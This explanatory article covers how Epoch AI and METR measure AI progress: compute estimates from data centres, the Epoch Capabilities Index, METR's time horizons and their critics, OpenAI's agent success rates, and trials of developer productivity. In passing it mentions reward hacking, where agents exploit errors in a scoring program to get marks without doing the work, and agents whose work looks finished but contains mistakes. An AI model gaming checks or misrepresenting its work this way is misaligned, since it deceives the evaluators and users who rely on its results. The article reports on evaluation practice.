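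The GPT-5 case also shows how much the measure leaves out. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. OpenAI projected that it would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

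Larger runs also don't guarantee better models. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announces Epoch AI's estimates of the total computing capacity that each of five leading developers uses for research, training and running its models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI accounted for 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. These totals are easier to estimate than the compute used in a single training run, because companies tell investors and the press about their power capacity and chip purchases.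 But a company's total doesn't show how much compute went into a particular model.

### Looking for data centres

A company need not disclose a training run, but it needs data centres to carry it out, and the largest of these use as much electricity as a small city. In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a public database of AI data centres to show how much computing capacity companies were building, and where. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

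Epoch finds the sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images: large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

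Local permits add details that a photograph can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit. The application often lists the number and size of the generators, and companies tend to install enough generator capacity to power the whole site. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

To estimate a site's computing capacity, Epoch usually starts with the cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so how much heat a building can remove indicates roughly how much power its chips can draw. Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans, then estimates their cooling capacity with a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which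 almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the power of the computing equipment by the power that each chip needs, including its share of servers and networking. It often has to guess the type of chip from who owns the building and when it opened. It then converts the total into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. By this measure, the largest known site in late 2026 was Musk's SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

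For some sites, several kinds of evidence agree fairly well. Epoch has six sources on the power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including company figures and its own models. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

The cooling method can also produce large errors. Epoch once calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. It later corrected the error. In principle, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. Epoch says that 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the figures it could compare them with. But Epoch had tuned the model partly on those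 same figures, so it may be less accurate for sites without them.

In December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of global AI compute, with a range of 30–79% because the world total is itself an estimate. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and many local governments do not put permits online. Epoch is also better at finding American sites than foreign ones, although its coverage abroad is growing.

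The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat. The Federation compares Epoch's database with a similar one from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to companies and does not publish it.

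The database shows only what companies could train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, but Microsoft may well use the site for something else. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent capacity from others under agreements that are often secret, so even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity may not reveal who is using it.

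Still, satellite images helped Epoch AI estimate the training compute of at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. From images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, Epoch concluded that the training had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That implies more compute than Epoch's earlier estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which was based on benchmark scores. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so even the lowest chip count and the shortest time give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. The highest values give about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation, more than ten times the benchmark estimate. The earlier figure was probably too low, because the hardware evidence is more direct.

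### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To measure what models can do, as well as what goes into them, Epoch needed a measure that would stay useful longer than a single benchmark such as FrontierMath. Early models fail nearly every problem in a hard benchmark and later ones solve nearly all of them, and in both cases the scores do little to show which model is better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which was harder, and examiners can then compare everyone else. Epoch treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

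Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. Epoch estimates all three at once from the scores and gives an average and a 90% interval for each model. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% doesn't show how far the model's capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

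Scores rise faster with ECI on benchmarks with a steeper slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. At 150, it should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

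The ECI scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". The points have meaning only through the benchmark scores they predict, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than a model at 130.

Scores also change when Epoch adds results or adjusts its method. Epoch first listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and later at 153.06. That difference equals less than a month of progress at the recent rate and is well inside the model's 90% interval, but it matters when comparing two leading models that are a point apart.

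The index is best known for showing that progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of by date. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in just under a year and on WeirdML in two and a half years.

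Benchmark scores probably did begin to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI tested several kinds of curve by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. In those three, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

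One of the more worrying theories about AI is that AI systems speed up AI research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. If this were already happening, progress should keep accelerating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, mentions detecting such acceleration as a possible use of the method. So far, the ECI shows faster progress since the jump, but at a steady rate. This is weak evidence against a feedback loop because the spacing of the scale depends on Epoch AI's statistical assumptions. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its paper tested only for a single moment of acceleration, when a real one might be gradual, and describes the work as "just an early attempt".

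The index doesn't measure whether AI became more useful at the same rate. Companies train reasoning models heavily on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks tend to contain similar problems because they are easy to mark. A model could therefore improve quickly on the index and more slowly at work where good answers are harder to define. METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, also began growing faster in 2024, but its growth sped up by 40%, compared with 90% for the ECI, and METR's tasks also have answers that can be checked. The agreement between the two makes it less likely that either speedup is a statistical accident, but it is weaker evidence about work that neither of them tests. Scores from before 2023, which help determine how slow progress was before the change, are particularly uncertain.

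The cause of the acceleration is also unclear. It coincided with reasoning models and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Companies might have achieved it through better methods or by using much more compute for this kind of training. Comparing each model's ECI with its training compute would be the obvious way to find out, but Epoch has no compute figure for some models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

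## How does METR measure what AI agents can do?

METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours of human work are much easier to understand than a score of 150 on Epoch's index, which has no natural unit, but they are also easier to misread.

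*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to address problems with ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark makers often pick problems because current models fail them, which makes the models look worse compared with people than they are. When models outgrow a benchmark, its scores aren't comparable with those on its replacement. Measuring ability in hours puts models from 2019 and 2025 on the same scale.

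### From tasks to hours

METR starts by collecting tasks that a computer can grade. The 2025 set had 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps in a programmer's work that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The other seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

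METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. For 21 tasks, it had no timings and relied on its researchers' estimates.

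Next, METR runs each AI model on each task several times, eight in the 2025 paper and six now. The model runs in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Before these runs, METR tests the model and scaffold together on a small set of practice tasks. Staff then check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the marks without doing the work, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, and if a task has a sliding score, the pass mark represents human performance. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks per model.

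The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The formula is nearly the same as Epoch's. The main difference is that Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it took the people it timed.

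Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 30-minute task is 120 minutes halved twice, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is 120 minutes doubled twice, so the agent succeeds about 23% of the time.

| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
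|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same formula gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, which occur when β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. Dividing by the slope β of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 120 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes.

That ratio of five is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon therefore still fails one in five tasks of less than half an hour. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

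### Common misreadings

The resulting graph became famous, and METR's staff think people read too much into it, as one of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review (quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson). The horizon measures how difficult a task is. Probably the most common mistake is to read it as how long an agent can work without help, when agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

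A model can reliably complete some tasks near its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model, so an employer can learn little from the horizon about whether a model can do a particular two-hour job.

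METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task for METR is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

### The first result: doubling every seven months

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted Kwa and colleagues' paper later in 2025.

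METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offered its findings as an explanation for why models beat experts on many benchmarks yet gave most people little help in their daily work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, could do some tasks that take experts hours, but it was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

METR is more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's time horizon. If its tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, it overestimates every model's horizon, but the growth rate hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues argued that even if their estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would still be able to do a large share of week-long software tasks within a decade.

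METR's researchers also read the records of some failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as often as GPT-4. The two sets are not strictly comparable, since o1 was failing at harder tasks, but they suggest that part of the progress came from getting better at recovering from mistakes.

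### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Most paid work has neither, and it usually involves other people, so an agent might do well on METR's tasks and still be of little use in an office.

Kwa and colleagues anticipated this and rated their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This supports the trend within METR's collection, but it is weaker evidence about work outside it, because even the messiest task in the collection was tidy enough for a computer to mark.

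In another test, METR used real changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If the ratio holds in general, a task that METR rates at eight hours would take someone who knows the project well about half an hour to an hour and a half.

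In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole, and not only with automatic tests. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons in fields other than software, though the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR ran a separate trial to find out whether AI tools save working programmers time.

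The objection is correct about the level, and METR largely agrees. Nobody could test in 2025 whether it is also correct about the rate of growth, because no company had published how often its agents succeeded at its employees' real work.

### A new set of tasks changes the trend

By the end of 2025 the best models were solving most of METR's tasks, and too few hard ones remained to show the models' limits. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The switch made only a small difference to the results.

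METR tested 14 models again. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. With the early models lower and the recent ones higher, the line became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

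The 2019 figures match partly because METR did not retest the three oldest models and used their old values in both columns.

None of the retested models had changed between the two measurements, so the faster growth since 2023 in the new column comes almost entirely from the choice of tasks. For this reason, critics say the vertical axis of the graph isn't a true scale of capability. The axis is measured in hours, but nobody has shown that going from one hour to two is as big a step for an AI agent as going from one month to two. How straight and how steep the line looks depends partly on which tasks METR included. METR acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

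In the 2025 data, task length explained 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of programming tasks from open-source projects, they again found exponential growth in time horizons, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 for the same period on their own tasks. Because the rate differs this much between collections, statements such as "horizons double several times a year" are much more trustworthy than a doubling time given to the day.

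### Few people timed the long tasks

METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new collection and estimated the rest. This is understandable, since paying several professionals to spend more than a day on each task is expensive and many of the professionals fail, but the long tasks determine the horizons of the best models.

If METR's estimates of how long tasks take were all double the true values, every long time horizon would be about double what it should be, an error of one doubling, or a few months of progress. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would also change the slope of the trend line. Estimates for tasks that nobody has timed could easily have such an error, in either direction.

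Even the measured task times may be biased. On the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR excludes the failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, but it counts AI agents' failures against them. People who would have needed the most time are probably the most likely to give up, so the recorded times for hard tasks may be too short, which would understate the agents' horizons. The contractors' lack of context has the opposite effect, because they need more time than an insider would. METR thinks its times are probably too long overall.

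### Above 16 hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), explains that the interval was so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones in the collection. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. METR's David Rein made a similar point on Twitter, writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

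Because there are so few failures, the result also depends more on how METR fits the curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been about 14.5 hours. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it barely affects the trend, but it is larger than some of the gaps between competing models that make headlines.

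On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, put the result at roughly 16 hours and reported that people on X took it as a sign that AI was "taking off". METR had established only that the model was at or beyond the limit of what its tasks could measure. In June, it published three different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and described them as not robust.

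METR does not measure every model. It says it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon, so a model's absence from the graph may only reflect METR's limited capacity.

### Work weeks and weak judgment

METR released a more thorough update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also found it increasingly difficult to measure these capabilities. METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that a computer cannot mark.

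On the tasks with checkable answers, the exponential growth continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Hamza Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. Doubling that every 3.6 months gives about 32 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

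Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

METR chose tasks like these because they resemble the parts of AI research that are hardest to automate, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Reinforcement learning has driven much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to apply to such decisions because it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one. If agents remain worse at these decisions than at programming, they could do more and more of the coding in an AI laboratory while people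 still decide what to build, and progress would speed up less than one would expect from the time horizon alone.

The models' judgment does seem to be improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and the best models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This is compatible with the staff finding nothing useful, because a passable design may still be one nobody wants to use. But a few ratings by METR's own employees don't establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects that to remain difficult on such tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

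### When would an agent complete a month-long task?

Kwa and colleagues defined a month of work as 167 hours and projected from their trend that AI agents would complete tasks of that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The faster doubling times give an earlier date. The table starts from two measured models, Claude Opus 4.5, which is about five doublings short of 167 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, which is about two short.

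| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Date from Claude Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes, November 2025) | Date from GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | March 2025 paper | September 2028 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | February 2027 | March 2027 |

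The choice of doubling time moves the date by 19 months when the projection starts from the older model, but by eight when it starts from the newer one, because fewer doublings remain. All the dates are for a 50% success rate. An agent that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would need a 50% horizon about five times as long, which would take roughly another eight months at the November rate.

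Even if METR's starting value in hours were ten times too high, AI agents would reach a given task length only about a year later than projected with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and almost two years later with one of seven months.

The larger assumption is that the trend will continue. In 2025 METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It sees no sign yet of the flattening expected in an S-shaped curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of the companies' computing budgets that they could no longer expand it as quickly. The slowdown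 had not arrived by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

Even if the extrapolation is right, the dates apply to month-long tasks like METR's, which a contractor new to the project could do alone from written instructions. Few real month-long projects can be done that way.

### How do agents do on real research tasks?

OpenAI has published the best evidence so far about real work. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks for its employees without help. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

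Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

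These rates are far below what METR's graph might suggest. If GPT-6 Astra can do week-long tasks half the time, it should seldom fail at three-hour ones. The writer Ramez Naam based a long critique on this gap, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day as METR's update. From the companies' data, he calculated that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI, and of about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

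He compared these figures with what METR's graph would predict for the latest models. METR had not measured all of those models, so he used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. Naam accepts that METR's numbers may be "narrowly correct" as measurements of a benchmark, but he objects to people using them to forecast how soon AI will take over AI research.

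A good part of the gap probably arises because the two organisations base their hours on different people. METR's hours are those of a contractor who is new to the project, while OpenAI's are presumably closer to those of its own researchers, who already know the code. In METR's 2025 test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on the same tasks, so a difference of that size would appear even if both sets of measurements were perfect. Naam estimates that this effect accounts for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a factor of at least three or four to explain. Messier tasks and unclear definitions of success could account for that, and METR had warned about both.

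His claim that the gap is growing is harder to answer. Putting OpenAI's published rates into METR's formula, with the shorter range treated as roughly three hours and the longer as six, gives a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but comparable. The 80% horizon, however, rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17, whereas the 50% and 80% horizons on METR's benchmark have always grown together.

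This calculation is crude because it uses two success rates per month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than either range. A small share of impossible tasks would also distort it. If one request in ten is too muddled for anyone to carry out, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, that alone would cut its 80% horizon by more than half and its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. Naam, who has more detailed data and corrects for such tasks, also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

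The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites OpenAI's caveat that its employees may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the agents' progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, which is the main advantage of an artificial test over records of real work.

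Still, the pattern in OpenAI's data matches how its researchers work with the agents. The researchers often have to supervise the agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to fix. OpenAI's previous report, from September, also counted tasks that agents completed with help. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

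## Do AI tools make skilled programmers faster?

A time horizon does not measure whether a person works faster with an AI tool than without one, so METR studied that separately. The answer is relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development, which METR later investigated at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davison's article for IBM, *Does AI really make coding faster?*, says companies that sell AI coding tools promised faster code, fewer bugs and less grunt work. Anyone could test these claims by buying the tools and paying programmers to try them, but few people had run a careful experiment on real work.

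*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), the best-known experiment, was a controlled trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. But the task was unlike most programmers' daily work, and the model had probably seen many examples of it in training. Other studies looked at real work and found that AI increased the number of lines of code, commits (saved changes to a program) or pull requests (proposals to add a change to a shared project) by 14–51%. These counts can rise without anyone finishing sooner, for example if the AI writes wordier code or a developer splits one change into three.

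### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

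Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the code.

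Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the number of tasks. METR measured only the time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Almost everybody had expected the opposite, including the 88 experts in economics and machine learning whom METR asked for forecasts:

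| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (interval: 102 to 139) |

The simple difference between the averages was larger, at 34%. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. The correction seems fair, since the developers predicted quite well which tasks would take long. The slowdown could still have been very small, because the lower end of the interval is 2%. The evidence that the developers misjudged the tools is much stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

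### Why were they slower?

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its answers, checking them, and sitting idle.

Becker and colleagues then considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

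- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left the AI little to add. The slowdown was greater on tasks they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and on average ten years old, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.
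- The AI did not use the unwritten knowledge that people pick up by working on a project.

The researchers found evidence against another six factors, including cheating (three cases in 54 recordings) and the use of outdated models. The remaining ten were unclear. One of these was that developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they had AI. If some of that extra code was useful, the time alone understates the tool's benefit. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the trial measured only time savings, which are one aspect of productivity.

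Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so inexperience with AI tools might explain the slowdown. However, Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used it, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They describe this part of the analysis as speculative, and splitting 16 people into subgroups leaves very few in each.

### Which finding belongs in the headline?

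The result was awkward for METR, which had published the time horizon graph four months earlier. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and that humanity was not ready for it. In a note on science communication, METR (2025) explained how it decided what to say.

METR considered leading with the developers' misjudgement, in a chart titled "Developers Overestimate Speedup". This finding had better statistical support, and METR thought it more likely to be true in other settings. But leading with it would have played down the slowdown METR had measured. If METR's staff were overestimating AI, presenting the result in the way they found most sensible would have misled people. So METR put the slowdown in the title and added as much context as would fit, including the developers' experience and the size of the projects. It added this context because it expected many people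 to see only the chart, and because many readers had taken its earlier time horizon paper to be about all kinds of work.

METR's paper on its trial cautions that AI might well speed up people who work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might help even the developers in the trial. The blog Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) described the trial as showing that developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who did not. That leaves out who the developers were and wrongly implies that METR compared two groups of people, when it compared tasks done by the same people. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, thought the result was relevant but warned against concluding that AI is useless.

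### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

The trial covered tools from February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR started another trial with newer tools, involving 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the data, which they warned were unreliable, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

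| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
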